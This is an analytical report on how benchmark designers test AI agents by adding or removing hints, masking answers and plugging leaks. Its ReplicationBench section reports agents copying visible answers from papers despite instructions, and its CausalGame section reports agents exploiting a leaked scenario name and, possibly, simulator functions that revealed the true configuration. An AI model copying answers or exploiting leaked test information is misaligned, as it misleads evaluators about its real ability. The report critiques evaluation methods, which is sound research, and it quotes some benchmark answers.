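The queries on music_brainz_20k ask about revenue from songs, and the agent has to recognise which records are of the same song. Without the hints, the three agents' passes fell from 23 of 45 runs to 8. The agents also spent far less, with GPT-5.5's cost for this dataset dropping from $6.80 to $1.80. This looks like the usaspending pattern, where an agent doesn't notice a problem and stops early, but here the scores also fell.

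These three queries account for most of Gemini's overall drop. Because each dataset counts equally, music_brainz_20k alone lowers Gemini's average by 2.7 points, out of a total drop of about 3.2 points calculated from the published scores for all 17 datasets. The reported drop of 4 points comes from subtracting rounded averages. On the other 16 datasets, Gemini did about as well without hints as with them.

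On civic_unstructured, which covers public projects and their funding, all three agents did better without the hints, and their combined passes rose from 43 of 150 runs to 73. This is broader evidence of misleading hints than the single crmarenapro case. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some hints may contain inconsistencies, and I expect this dataset's file is a good place to look for them. But the two datasets were singled out only after the results were known, and among 17 datasets some large changes would probably occur by chance. A repeat run would help, as would a fourth condition in which each query comes with only the hints that apply to it. If the civic_unstructured scores rose in that condition too, irrelevant hints would be the likely cause.

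### What the small changes support

Ma and colleagues call the changes marginal, at most 5 points in either direction. This fairly describes the averages, but they report no confidence intervals. The power calculation in the previous section gave a 95% interval of about ±4.8 points for a benchmark with the same number of tasks and runs, and nearly all of these changes fall within it.

The published scores suggest that the real uncertainty is larger. In a rough calculation that treats the 17 datasets as independent samples, the 95% interval for the effect of removing the hints extends about 7 points either way for Claude and Gemini, and about 8 for GPT-5.5. All three intervals include zero, and none of the agents would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. According to the captions of the per-dataset tables, some datasets may also include queries that had not yet run, although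 the stated total of 4,680 runs would mean that none are missing. Any missing queries would make the comparison less exactly paired.

The researchers found no large average dependence on the hints for these three agents, but this doesn't rule out an effect. The music and civic results suggest that the hints had sizeable effects in both directions.

A small change also doesn't mean that the agents could do without the information in the hints. The designers count 64 of the 104 queries as needing domain knowledge that an agent can't infer from the data, and they wrote the hints files partly to supply it. All five stockmarket queries need such knowledge, yet Claude and GPT-5.5 each scored 12 points higher on them without the hints, probably because they had already learned the relevant finance in training. A query's wording can also supply the knowledge, as in crmarenapro query 12, which defines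 the sales cycle.

The experiment also wasn't a test for leaks, since the hints were legitimate help.

### When the hints explain the software

*MatToolBench* reports much larger drops. Its agents use specialist materials-science software, either by clicking and typing on a screen or by writing Python code that queries a database. The researchers removed the domain-specific instructions for two models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Doubao-seed-1-8.

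| Task group | Model | With hints | Without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADE (X-ray diffraction, on screen) | Doubao | 25% | 5% |
| DigitalMicrograph (electron microscopy, on screen) | Doubao | 20% | 0% |
| Materials Project (database, by code) | GPT-5.4 | 15% | 0% |
| OPTIMADE (database, by code) | Doubao | 70% | 70% |
| OPTIMADE (database, by code) | GPT-5.4 | 85% | 75% |

Each group has only 20 tasks, so GPT-5.4's fall from 15% to 0% is a loss of three tasks. If three results changed at random, all three would be losses one time in eight. The combined evidence is stronger because scores on the on-screen tasks fell consistently. But the researchers left two on-screen programs out of the ablation because they considered the interfaces self-explanatory, so the effect on the whole benchmark would probably be smaller than these examples suggest.

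The failures have fairly mundane causes. JADE opens a dialog box at startup that prevents the agent from loading the task's file. DigitalMicrograph starts with a floating panel that can cover the name of the imported file. For the code tasks, the full prompt includes an example of how to call the database's Python library. Without that example, the model has to remember the library's conventions, which is harder for Materials Project because its conventions keep changing. OPTIMADE has a standard query syntax that the models may have learned well in training, which would explain why removing the example made little difference there.

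None of this is evidence of a leak, because an instruction for closing a dialog box doesn't reveal a task's answer or source, and it would be just as useful with new, unpublished data. If removing it stops the agent from opening the file, the run can't show whether the agent knows how to analyse a diffraction pattern. The score with hints measures that skill more closely, because the score without them also depends on knowing the program's quirks. Both are worth measuring, since a laboratory might want an agent that needs no instructions.

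The code example would be a leak if it requested the same property of the same material as one of the tasks. Researchers could rule this out by comparing the example with the tasks, or by replacing it with one about an unrelated material. If the score did not drop after the replacement, the agent was probably using the example to learn the library's syntax rather than to copy an answer.

A third part of the ablation has a confound. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to produce 16 figures in the plotting program OriginPro. It exported 9 with a template script and instructions, 8 with the instructions alone, and 3 with neither. But in the last condition the researchers also stopped the environment from opening OriginPro's code editor automatically. The drop from 8 to 3 therefore combines the effects of removing the instructions and removing a setup step. Opening the editor automatically in all three conditions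 would have separated these effects.

### Questions written without hints

Designers can also avoid hints from the start. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) introduces WebDetective, a benchmark of 200 questions that agents answer by following links between Wikipedia pages. The paper also counts clues in a question's wording as hints, which this report has not done so far.

A path hint spells out the steps to the answer, as in "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" A specification hint describes the answer through a combination of attributes. It could describe the same man as a former footballer who presents on a particular radio station and is at least 20 years older than his wife. WebDetective uses the question "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?", which contains neither kind of hint.

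On the open web, that version would probably be the easiest of the three because many pages name a famous person's father. The designers therefore altered their copy of Wikipedia. They started from a question whose answer was one link away, removed that link, and searched for the shortest remaining chain of pages. They then masked names so that each person on the chain could be found only from the previous page. An agent using only the pages can go from Kane to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and then to her husband Graham. This masking covers names in the pages, not web addresses in the prompt.

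The designers also filtered the questions with a large language model, Qwen3-235B. They kept a question only if the model failed to answer it from memory, succeeded with the full chain of evidence, and failed whenever one piece was missing. People then checked the remaining questions.

The best of 25 models passed 56% of WebDetective's questions. The paper concludes that current systems are good at following a path but fail when they have to discover one. This is plausible, but comparing WebDetective with older benchmarks is weak evidence for it, because the older benchmarks have different questions and use different collections of pages. WebDetective's designers also removed the hints, masked the pages and discarded questions that a strong model could answer from memory, and any one of these changes could lower the score.

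In a paired ablation, the same agents would answer each question with and without its hints, using the same 200 chains and masked pages. The designers have already written all three versions of the Kane Cornes question, which have the same answer. If every question had such versions, the difference in results between them would measure the effect of the wording much more directly.

Even then, the wording can change the logic of the task. The husband of a brother's stepmother is Kane's father only if the two brothers have the same father. An agent could visit every page on the chain and still reasonably hesitate to answer the hint-free question, whereas the path-hinted version asks only for the husband. Some of the measured difference might come from this extra inference rather than from the difficulty of finding the path.

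### When the grader gets the hints

In all these experiments the hints were for the agent, but a grader can get hints too. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) used a large model, Gemini 3 Pro, to generate training examples for a smaller web agent. The large model wrote tasks along with hints about what success should look like, such as a confirmation message on the settings page. It then attempted the tasks without seeing the hints. A separate instance read each transcript along with the hints and judged whether the attempt had succeeded.

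The researchers removed the hints from the judge's prompt and had it reassess the same transcripts. Its verdict changed on 632 of 2,968 (21.3%). They report that 144 of these changed from success to failure, which leaves 488 that changed from failure to success. The measured success rate would rise by almost 12 points, although the agent's work was the same.

Lù and Reddy call the 144 cases false positives that the hints had helped catch. But catching a false positive should turn a success into a failure, and they describe the reverse. If their label is right and the direction is wrong, the success rate would fall by almost 12 points instead, but the lesson for hint ablation would be the same.

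It is also unclear which verdicts were more accurate, since the researchers didn't compare the judge with human labels. Some flips may be noise, because a model can give different verdicts on the same transcript, and the researchers randomised the order of the judge's answer options. Judging the transcripts twice with the hints would show how often this happens. Some indirect evidence suggests that the hints helped. A small model trained on 600 examples selected with hints passed 37.8% of 381 test tasks, against 35.4% for one trained on examples selected without them, a difference of only about nine tasks.

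A hint ablation must not change the grading. If the same hints file goes to both the agent and a model grader, deleting it changes both the agent's work and the standard for judging it. Researchers should remove the hints only from the agent's prompt and leave the grader's information as it was. The Data Agent Benchmark avoids this problem because its graders are fixed Python functions that don't use the hints file.

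The grading can also change in less obvious ways. MatToolBench grades on-screen tasks partly by recognising text on the final screen. If an agent imports the right file but leaves DigitalMicrograph's floating panel over the file's name, the run might be marked as a failure. Some of the drop from 20% to 0% could therefore come from grading errors. Researchers could check the failed runs for files that the agent had in fact imported.

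## Experiments that add hints in steps

When an agent fails a task in every run, the task may be too hard for it, the instructions may be unclear, or the grader may be rejecting correct answers. Benchmark designers often add hints to find out which. If an agent passes with extra help, the task has a solution that the grader accepts, and the kind of help it needed suggests which step it had been missing. Edwards and colleagues give both reasons for the hints in RExBench.

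Researchers sometimes call this "hint ablation" too, but it doesn't test whether an agent exploits something in the published prompt, because everything in that prompt stays. For the river task, they would start from the version without hints, then add the name of the function to change, then write out the steps for delaying each upstream series. (Some researchers also insert hints to see whether a model admits to using them, but that tests its honesty.)

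### Where to look, then what to do

Each of the 12 RExBench tasks extends a published AI paper. One tests whether it is harder for language models to learn a new meaning for an existing word than for an invented one. With the first level of hints, agents learn where to look, and with the second they also get the implementation steps. Edwards and colleagues ran every agent five times per task at each hint level, so each success rate below comes from 60 runs. The agents couldn't execute Python, so they submitted untested code.

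| Agent | No hints | Where to look | Implementation steps as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Claude 4 Sonnet | 33% | 43% | 43% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 27% | 37% | 43% |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | 40% | 35% |
| OpenHands, Claude 4.5 Opus (later run) | 42% | 62% | 50% |
| aider, o4-mini | 3% | 20% | 17% |

OpenHands and aider are open-source harnesses. OpenHands lets the model explore the code over many turns, while aider has it make all the edits at once. In the main experiment, the best success rate rose from 33% to 43% with hints. The researchers had expected the second level of hints to help substantially more than the first, but GPT-5 was the only agent in the table that gained anything from it.

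The averages are very uncertain. With first-level hints, Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands passed 26 runs, compared with 20 without them. It gained 11 passes on four tasks and lost 5 on three others. A rough calculation from the per-task scores, treating the 12 tasks as a sample, gives a 95% interval from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 35.

Some individual tasks are more informative because hints changed several agents' results in the same way. Entity Tracking asks the agent to run an existing experiment on a model that also accepts images. Without hints, the four OpenHands agents in the table failed all 20 runs, and the code crashed every time. They had edited the right file in each run, so they already knew where to make the change. With first-level hints, they passed 16 of 20 runs. The hints probably supplied some other fact that the code needed, such as a setting for the new model.

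On Explain then Translate, which requires a measure of program complexity, the agents were instead missing part of the method. In aider, three Claude models and GPT-5 edited the right file in all 20 runs without hints. Their code ran in 18 of them but never gave the right result. No runs passed with first-level hints, while 16 passed with the implementation steps.

More detailed hints can also make an agent worse. In the Othello task, the agent changes how a small classifier represents a game board. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands passed all five runs without hints and all five with first-level hints, but failed all five with the implementation steps. The steps named a helper function that it couldn't use correctly, while with less advice it had written the same logic itself. The hint was sound, since Claude 4 Sonnet followed it in the same harness and passed every run. Chance is an unlikely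 explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also fell from three passes to none in aider. Ma and colleagues blame some of their losses on hints that didn't apply to the question, but this hint did apply and led the model to an approach it was bad at.

The runs with hints confirmed that ten of the twelve tasks are solvable. No agent passed the other two, VariErr-NLI and Reasoning or Reciting, in 210 runs per task. Both have a solution that an expert wrote and a second author validated, but it's less clear whether the instructions contain enough information to reach it. On Reasoning or Reciting, the code from Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 in OpenHands ran without errors in all ten runs with detailed hints but still gave the wrong numbers. Having a skilled person work from the same instructions would better test whether they are sufficient.

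### When the agent gets the reference solution

*InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu et al., 2025) went further and gave the agent the reference solution as a hint. Its 20 tasks come from AI research papers, and the agent receives each paper's code with the central idea removed. A score of about 80 means the agent matched the reference solution. According to the researchers, an experienced person who followed the hint could earn about 80% of the score. They compared results with and without the hint for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.

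| Research area | Without the solution | With the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Loss design | 12.98 | 22.65 |
| Reward design | 11.56 | 15.06 |
| Data construction | 25.47 | 15.21 |
| Data filtering | 30.89 | 16.87 |
| Data augmentation | 22.73 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold construction | 36.63 | 21.04 |
| Weighted average | 24.01 | 13.88 |

Loss design and reward design mean writing the formulas that a model learns from. Wu and colleagues say these areas normally require exploration, which the agent could skip once it had the solution. On the three kinds of data task, they think the agent tried to copy the solution exactly, made small errors in the training and inference scripts, and ended up with something worse than the simple method it would have devised itself. They don't explain the drop in scaffold construction, which involves writing the software around a model, but the same explanation could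 apply.

Weak coding explains why the agent couldn't carry out the solution, but not why it stuck with that solution when the task allowed any method. Researchers could investigate this by supplying the solution as working code, or by telling the agent that it may ignore the hint. The results are also uncertain because the table has no error bars and the 20 tasks are spread over six areas, an average of just over three per area. The 3.5-point gain in reward design could easily be noise, and a few broken scripts could have caused much of the collapse in data augmentation.

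So even a reference solution isn't a positive control like writing 7.4 into the river prompt. The agent still has to build it.

### A simulator with missing physics

The most careful of these experiments comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) studied what agents do when one of their tools is wrong.

The agent has to measure how well a plate of unknown material conducts heat, how much heat it stores and how fast it loses heat to the air. It starts with temperature readings from one heating experiment and can design four more. It also gets a simulator that it can fit to the readings. For each property, it reports an estimate and a range meant to contain the true value with 95% probability.

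In many tasks the simulator lacks some of the real physics. The plate may contain a glued joint, its conductivity may change with temperature, or it may lose heat by radiation or through its sides. The agent isn't told what the simulator leaves out. In one example with a glued joint, the simulator's best fit looks nearly perfect, but the fitted conductivity is 12% too low. The researchers know the true value because the "real" plate is itself a more detailed simulation.

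An expert would look for an experiment in which the simulator is accurate, or else report a wider range. For example, gentle heating keeps the plate near room temperature, so its conductivity hardly changes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often did this without a hint, and its coverage, the percentage of its ranges that contained the truth, was 94% on the tasks with missing physics. At their default settings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 reached only 62%, 56% and 49%.

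An agent could raise its coverage by reporting enormous ranges, so the main score also charges for width. For a range from $l$ to $u$ and a true value $y$, all on a base-10 logarithmic scale, the interval score is

$$IS = (u-l) + 40\,(l-y)_+ + 40\,(y-u)_+$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Lower is better. In one development task the true conductivity was 0.70, and Opus reported a range of 0.80 to 1.75. The width costs log(1.75/0.80) = 0.34. The range misses the truth by log(0.80/0.70) = 0.058, which costs 40 times as much, or 2.32. The total is 2.66. Astra reported 0.68 to 0.72 on the same task and scored 0.025.

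### Four versions of the prompt

Weston and colleagues added hints to separate what a model "does not think to" do from what it can't do. They ran the three Claude models on 66 tasks, three times each, with four versions of the prompt. The simulator lacked physics in 38 of these tasks.

| Version | What it says |
|---|---|
| A | No hint. The basic prompt explains that narrow ranges that miss lose heavily, and needlessly wide ones lose a little. |
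| B | General scientific practice: check that the data can determine each property, treat patterned errors as possible missing physics, make sure the numerical settings are fine enough, and stop when the evidence is sufficient. |
| H | The fitting tool's ranges "assume the supplied model is exactly right". If the evidence shows otherwise, estimate the possible bias and widen the ranges. |
| S | If the simulator is inadequate, find conditions where it is "nonetheless accurate", such as weaker heating, shorter times or sensors away from the fault. Confirm that it fits those data, and use only them. |

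The researchers compared each hint with version A using a paired bootstrap. This method redraws the tasks at random many times, with repeats allowed, to see how much the average paired difference varies. The ranges in brackets below are the resulting 95% intervals for the tasks with missing physics.

| Model | Coverage change with H, in points | Coverage change with S, in points | Interval score with S |
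|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 0 (−2 to +3) | +4 (−2 to +10) | 2.5 times better (1.6 to 3.8) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | −1 (−5 to +4) | 0 (−5 to +6) | 1.6 times better (1.2 to 2.3) |
| Haiku 5.5 | +1 (−3 to +5) | +7 (+1 to +14) | 1.8 times better (1.4 to 2.5) |

H, which asked for wider ranges, had no detectable effect on coverage. The null result is unusually precise, with all three intervals for the change in coverage within about 5 points of zero, although the researchers hadn't fixed a margin for an equivalence test. But version A already explained the scoring, and in several task families it also asked for ranges that reflect "any inadequacy of the supplied model". H mostly repeated this request and suggested a way to carry it out. Version B helped only Opus, whose score became 1.4 times better.

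Stating the strategy improved the scores by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5. The models' estimates moved closer to the true values, but their ranges also narrowed, so the true values often remained outside them. For a true value of 0.70, a range of 1.15 to 1.25 scores 8.66, while a range of 0.80 to 1.75 scores 2.66, which is about three times better even though neither range contains 0.70.

Of the four flaws, S worked best on conductivity that changed with temperature, where coverage rose from 73% to 98% for Opus and from 81% to 98% for Sonnet. Where the plate lost heat through its sides, coverage fell from 35% to 32% for Opus and from 28% to 22% for Sonnet. Shorter experiments help with side losses, and well-placed sensors help with joints. S includes both remedies, but the models mainly turned down the heater. To choose the right remedy, an agent has to work out what the simulator is missing, and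 Opus never named side loss in 33 unhinted runs. Diagnosis may therefore be the step missing from S, and a fourth hint that named the flaw would test this.

S also covers only one way of solving the problem. In a separate experiment without hints, Weston and colleagues had the models reason more. Opus scored 23 times better at its highest reasoning setting than at its default, and its coverage rose to 93%. It ran a gentle experiment in only 18% of those runs. Instead, it mostly identified the missing physics and chose which of its existing data to trust. Someone who saw only the results for S might have concluded that Opus couldn't do these tasks.

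### Repeating the test on fresh tasks

The researchers wrote S after reading the records of Astra's runs on the same test tasks. Although S contains no answers, its advice may suit the peculiarities of those tasks and help much less on others.

They therefore repeated the comparison on new tasks and pre-registered it, recording their plan before the tasks existed. Their main outcome was the paired change in interval score when the simulator lacked physics, and they would count it as a success only if the whole 95% interval showed an improvement. They then created the tasks using the same generator with new random seeds, and froze the set before running any model. They reported one departure from the plan. The generator couldn't make the flaw as severe as intended for five seeds, which left 63 tasks, 34 of them with missing physics.

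The improvement held for all three models. Scores were 2.2 times better for Opus (1.5 to 3.3), 1.7 times for Sonnet (1.2 to 2.4) and 1.7 times for Haiku (1.3 to 2.2). Coverage again changed little, by 1, 0 and 4 points. The models followed the advice. Opus, for example, ran a gentle experiment in 93% of runs instead of 6%.

This largely rules out the possibility that S worked only because of quirks in the first set. It doesn't show that the advice would help with other scientific problems, because the new tasks have the same plate, tools and four kinds of flaw as the first.

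### Finding the page and making the decision

*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents that act as moderators, reviewing Wikipedia edits, refund requests in an online shop and posts on a copy of Reddit. The information they see first often suggests the wrong decision, and the decisive evidence is on other pages. The researchers tested eight models on a sample of 115 tasks. In the hinted condition, they added keywords from the correct solution, such as an instruction to check a user's actual comments.

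| Domain | Change in required pages visited | Change in decision score |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | +16.0 points | +11.4 points |
| Reddit | +9.0 points | +7.9 points |
| Wikipedia | +3.2 points | 0 points |

On Wikipedia, five of the eight models made worse decisions with hints, with the largest drop, 13.0 points, for Qwen-3 32B. Sakib and colleagues conclude that the hints solved the navigation problem and exposed a deeper one. They suggest that agents find contradictory evidence but can't use it to overrule a plausible first impression, though they haven't tested this.

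The paper's own results suggest a simpler explanation, that agents decide better when they have seen more of the evidence. Without hints, the models visited about 30% of the required Wikipedia pages on average, and most of that was the starting page, which loads automatically. Hints raised the figure only to about 33%, so the agents still missed two thirds of the evidence. The decision gains in the three domains also follow the same order as the navigation gains, as one would expect if this explanation is right.

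The hinted navigation scores are also somewhat too high, because the researchers used the better result from two types of hint for each model and domain. The better of two noisy results tends to beat a single run even when neither hint helps. The individual drops in score are uncertain too. The 115 tasks are split over three domains, so Gemini 3.0 Flash's 5.7-point drop on Wikipedia amounts to only two or three tasks.

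### Locating the missing step

When a hint contains several facts, a higher score with the hint can show that the agent lacked something, but not which fact mattered. *Memphis* (2026) describes a simulated task in which an agent has to get lamps made. The hint covers where to buy parts, who can wire them, and that phone stands work well but are scarce. An agent running on the model Sol produced a mean of 9.2 lamps per trial with the hint (95% interval 7.4 to 11.2) and 1.0 without it (0.0 to 2.6). The intervals are far apart even with only five trials of each kind. Evidence of which part of the hint helped comes from the agent's decisions. Without the hint, the agent turned down folding stands because it compared their price with that of an electrical part, when it should have compared it with the budget.

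Giving hints separately makes it easier to find why an agent fails. In a task from *The Agent's First Day* (2026), the agent reads population data from images, calculates the cost and exposure of different channels, and selects the best combination. Without hints, it scored 0.31. With the correct population data, it scored 0.62, because its calculations were now right but its selection method wasn't. When the researchers instead told it to treat the selection as a knapsack problem, the standard problem of choosing the most valuable items within a limit, it scored 0.85. Its final answer was still wrong because it was using its own incorrect data. The score includes credit for intermediate steps, so 0.85 doesn't mean the agent had nearly solved the task. Cumulative hints like those in RExBench would have corrected the data first, hiding the remaining error.

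A gain shows that the hint was enough to get this agent past a step where it had been failing. Other kinds of help might also have worked, as more reasoning did for Opus. If there is no gain, the agent may be unable to complete a later step or to use that particular hint.

### Leaks in the original prompt

Adding a hint reveals little about leaks because any leak in the original prompt is present in both conditions. Suppose an agent doing the river task copies 7.4 from a public version of the paper. It passes with or without the hint about the delay, and so does a skilled agent that thinks of the delay by itself. A large gain from the hint doesn't rule out a leak either, since the agent may be copying the answers to some tasks and need the hint for others.

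Two RExBench tasks, COGS and Othello, use extensions that other researchers had already proposed in a second published paper. Without hints, the four OpenHands agents in the earlier table passed 38 of 40 runs on these two tasks and 39 of 200 on the other ten. The two tasks may simply be easy. COGS, for example, mostly involves training a model without stopping early. But the models may also have learned about the published extensions in training. Edwards and colleagues kept their own solutions private, so agents can't find those, but they could still know the earlier work.

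Adding hints can't distinguish these explanations, because agents that already pass almost every run have little room to improve. Researchers would have to remove information, such as the names and results in the second paper, and see whether the scores fell.

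## Experiments that remove leaked answers and names from the task files

A published paper contains its own results, so designers who ask an agent to replicate one have to decide whether to hide them. *ReplicationBench*, the astrophysics benchmark, masked the results and also ran the agents on unmasked papers to measure how much difference the masking made.

The benchmark has 111 tasks from 20 papers, and the answer to each is one or more numbers. One of the easiest tasks is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four criteria (the answer is 864,268). The agent gets the manuscript, the data and tools for running code. It earns credit for a task only if every number is within a tolerance that the paper's authors supplied.

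Under the prompt's instructions, the agent must compute every result, must never fall back on values quoted in the paper, and should return nothing for a result it can't compute.

### Masking the manuscripts

The agent needs many of the numbers in a manuscript to follow the method, so a masking program can't delete them all. The researchers therefore split each manuscript into chunks of about a paragraph and gave them to a language model, along with the abstract, the task descriptions and the correct answers. The model had to copy the text exactly, with mask tokens in place of the answers. The researchers also removed the figures. As a stress test, a language model looked for answers that the masking had missed. The masking and stress test together cost less than $5 per paper.

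This procedure should catch an answer that the paper states outright, but it could more easily miss one that the agent can work out from other numbers. Suppose the invented river paper says that the single-gauge model has an error of 12.3 cm and that the upstream gauges reduce it by 40%. The agent can multiply 12.3 by 0.6 and get 7.4 without training anything, even if black bars cover every 7.4 in the paper.

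Masking also doesn't remove copies elsewhere. The prompt includes instructions to install packages with pip and not to download the paper's original code, so the agents probably had some internet access and might have been able to fetch the published version.

### Scores with the answers visible

The first two columns of scores below compare masked and unmasked manuscripts. The last column comes from a separate test in which the models had no tools for running code and had to guess every answer. It shows the higher of the rates with and without extended thinking.

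| Model | Masked | Unmasked | Change in points | Guessing without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 46% | +27 | 8.1% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 23% | +9 | 8.0% |
| o3 | 16% | 24% | +8 | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 22% | +7 | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 16% | −2 | 2.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 19% | 16% | −3 | 5.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 22% | 19% | −3 | 5.1% |

The masked scores are averages of six runs, but each unmasked score comes from a single run. On a smaller companion set of 11 papers, scores could vary by about 5 points between runs. The three small decreases are therefore probably noise, and the gains of 7 to 9 points are suggestive but uncertain.

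Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain is much too large for that explanation. With masking, it scored 33% even when the researchers counted its best attempt at each task, which is 13 points lower than it scored in a single run with the answers visible.

The researchers say that "certain agents" scored at least 15 to 20% higher without masking, but in their tables only Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained that many points. They describe Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini as particularly prone to using visible answers or other fallbacks. o3 gained almost as much as o4-mini, so the scores alone don't explain why they named o4-mini and not o3.

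Like any paired difference, the 27-point gain doesn't measure the share of answers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet copied. The model still failed more than half the benchmark, so it evidently didn't copy every answer it could have. The researchers report that it often copied only after several failed attempts at the computation, which would explain why it didn't copy more.

All seven models date from 2025, so these results are a poor guide to what current agents would do. The four models that gained are the four oldest, going by the version dates in the paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result shows that the unmasked papers contained plenty to copy, so the three newer models may have obeyed the instruction. But three null results from single runs are weak evidence that newer models have learned to obey it, and newer models did pick up leaked information in a different benchmark, CausalGame.

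### Answers the models could guess

The test without tools was meant to measure memorisation. The researchers consider leakage a minor concern because all the rates were below 9%, though they caution that this isn't a strict upper bound. However, for o3 and o4-mini, 8% is about half of the masked score.

This doesn't mean that half of their passes were guesses, because the normal prompt forbids guessing and the models may have guessed correctly on easy tasks that they could also compute. Comparing the results task by task would show how much the correct guesses overlap with the passes under the normal prompt. A correct guess may come from memory of the paper, general knowledge of astrophysics, or a clue that the masking missed.

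The four models that gained from visible answers were also the four best guessers. With only seven models, this may be a coincidence, or those four may be more likely than the others to submit numbers they haven't computed.

An additional condition with no tools and unmasked papers would show how many answers a model can read directly from the text when told to try. Without that number, it is hard to say whether o4-mini used most of the available shortcuts or only a few.

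### A scenario name that gave away the trap

A leak can help an agent even if it doesn't contain the answer. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find the cause of a problem when the obvious pattern in the data is misleading. The agent designs drones by choosing how strongly to protect each component. It can test up to 200 drones in at most ten batches, then submits one final design. The score is the percentage of drones that survive out of 1,000 built to that design.

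In one family of scenarios, drones with working antennas emit signals that enemies can detect. The best strategy is to leave the antennas unprotected so that storms destroy them, but agents tend to assume that more protection is better. The basic scenario was internally named "antenna_trap".

The simulator accidentally revealed these names to agents that asked which settings were valid, because its reply included a field with the scenario's name. Chen and colleagues noticed the leak because some agents were suspiciously well informed in their reports. In one log, an agent saw the name "deployment_zone_trap_env_shift" and concluded that conditions would change between the tests and the final evaluation, though it had collected no data that suggested this.

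The leak affected thirteen models. Grok-4.20 repeated the hidden name in its final report in 20% of trials and GLM-5.1 in 62%, with stronger models generally repeating it more often. Chen and colleagues then removed the name and compared survival rates. They report that the leak raised survival by 9 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, with a mean of 18.5. For GLM-5.1, survival was 94% with the name and 66% without it.

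The name plausibly helped. In one failed run, the agent didn't use the name in its reasoning, and it kept adding protection without ever trying to set the antenna's protection to zero. The words "antenna trap" would have suggested that experiment immediately. But the size of the effect is much less certain because of how Chen and colleagues selected the trials.

### Comparing only the trials that mention the name

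The reported gains are for "leaked trials", which appear to be those where the agent repeated the name in its report. The other trials don't seem to count as leaked, even though the name was available in them too. The comparison is unfair if agents mention the name more often in trials that would have gone well anyway.

For example, suppose half the scenarios are easy, with 80% survival, and half are hard, with 50%. The name has no effect on survival, but agents mention it in 60% of easy trials and 20% of hard ones. Three quarters of the trials that mention the name are then easy, so their average survival is 72.5%, compared with 65% over all trials. The leak therefore appears to raise survival by 7.5 points.

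Something like this may have happened with GLM-5.1. The researchers don't say whether they restricted the comparison to the scenarios where it had repeated the name, but its 66% without the name matches its average over all 14 scenarios, 66.5%, which suggests that they didn't. Two scenarios are far harder than the rest, and leaving them out raises GLM-5.1's average to 73%. If it rarely repeated the name in those two, about 6 of its 28 points would come from the mix of scenarios.

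The 94% is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Chen and colleagues calculate that the best possible designs give 78 to 85% survival, depending on the scenario family. Some of these limits seem too low, since Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 92.6% in one antenna scenario without the leak. But even if the antenna limits are ignored, 94% is difficult to reach. If GLM-5.1 had three trials in each of the 14 scenarios, 62% of its trials would be 26, and only 18 trials were in the antenna family. To average 94%, every drone would have to survive in all 18, and the other eight trials would have to reach the calculated optimum of about 80%. The figure probably describes a different set of trials.

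Selection can also happen within a scenario. An agent that finds the trap has a reason to discuss it in the report and may use the name there, while an agent that read the same name and failed may not mention it. Success would then partly explain why the agent mentioned the name, rather than the mention explaining the success.

For similar reasons, the 20 to 62% range doesn't measure how often agents exploited the leak, although Chen and colleagues call it a "hacking rate". An agent can use the name without mentioning it, or repeat it as a label without learning anything from it.

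The fix changed the name and also blocked access to the simulator's administrative functions, some of which returned the true configuration. The before-and-after difference may therefore include the effect of losing those functions, at least for any agents that could reach them.

### Assigning the name at random

A randomised experiment would avoid most of these problems. For each model and scenario, the researchers would show the real name in a random half of the trials and a neutral code such as "scenario_07" in the other half. Everything else would be identical, including the blocked administrative functions. The researchers would compare the two groups using every trial, whether or not the agent mentioned the name.

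This comparison measures the effect of making the name available. If only some agents request the list of settings, the average effect will be smaller than the effect on those that see the name. The researchers could also compare only the trials where the agent requested the list. This is fair because the agent doesn't know which name it will get until after its first request, so the name can't influence whether it makes that request. Selecting trials by what the agent writes in the report isn't fair, because the name can influence what it writes.

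A third group of agents could be shown a misleading name from another scenario family. If their survival fell below the neutral group's, that would show they relied on the name more than on their own data.

The researchers would also have to check the rest of the prompt. The templates in the appendix of *CausalGame* are headed "Antenna Trap Experiment". Agents may never have seen this heading, but if it was part of the prompt, removing the name from the simulator's replies would have left much of the leak in place.

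### Masking as a precaution

Most designers who remove answers do so to protect the benchmark, and don't test how agents would have done with the answers left in. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf et al., 2025) describes one such benchmark, AutoExperiment. It gives an agent a machine-learning paper and its code with some functions missing. The agent has to write the functions, run the experiments and report results within 5% of those from the original code. The researchers removed all numerical results from the papers to prevent cheating.

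Masking the results is a sensible precaution, but they report no runs with the results left in. We therefore can't tell from their scores how often agents would have copied the results, or whether the masking made any difference. *ReplicationBench* masked its papers for the same reason, but it also tested agents on unmasked papers, which made the masking an experiment. Designers who can't run a whole benchmark twice could make the same comparison on a random sample of tasks.

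The "progressive code masking" in the subtitle of Kim and colleagues' paper means varying the number of missing functions to make the task harder. With one function missing, four models from 2024 and early 2025 passed between 27% and 37% of tasks. With two missing, none passed more than 10%. The agents had more code to write, so the drop was not caused by removing leaked answers.

One ablation removed the entire text of the papers. With one function missing from the code, GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the 85 tasks with the paper and 34.1% without it, a difference of one task. The agent could often infer the missing function from the surrounding code. The paper mattered more when more code was missing, and with four functions missing, the agent failed every task without it. The text no longer contained results, so this ablation measured the value of the method description.

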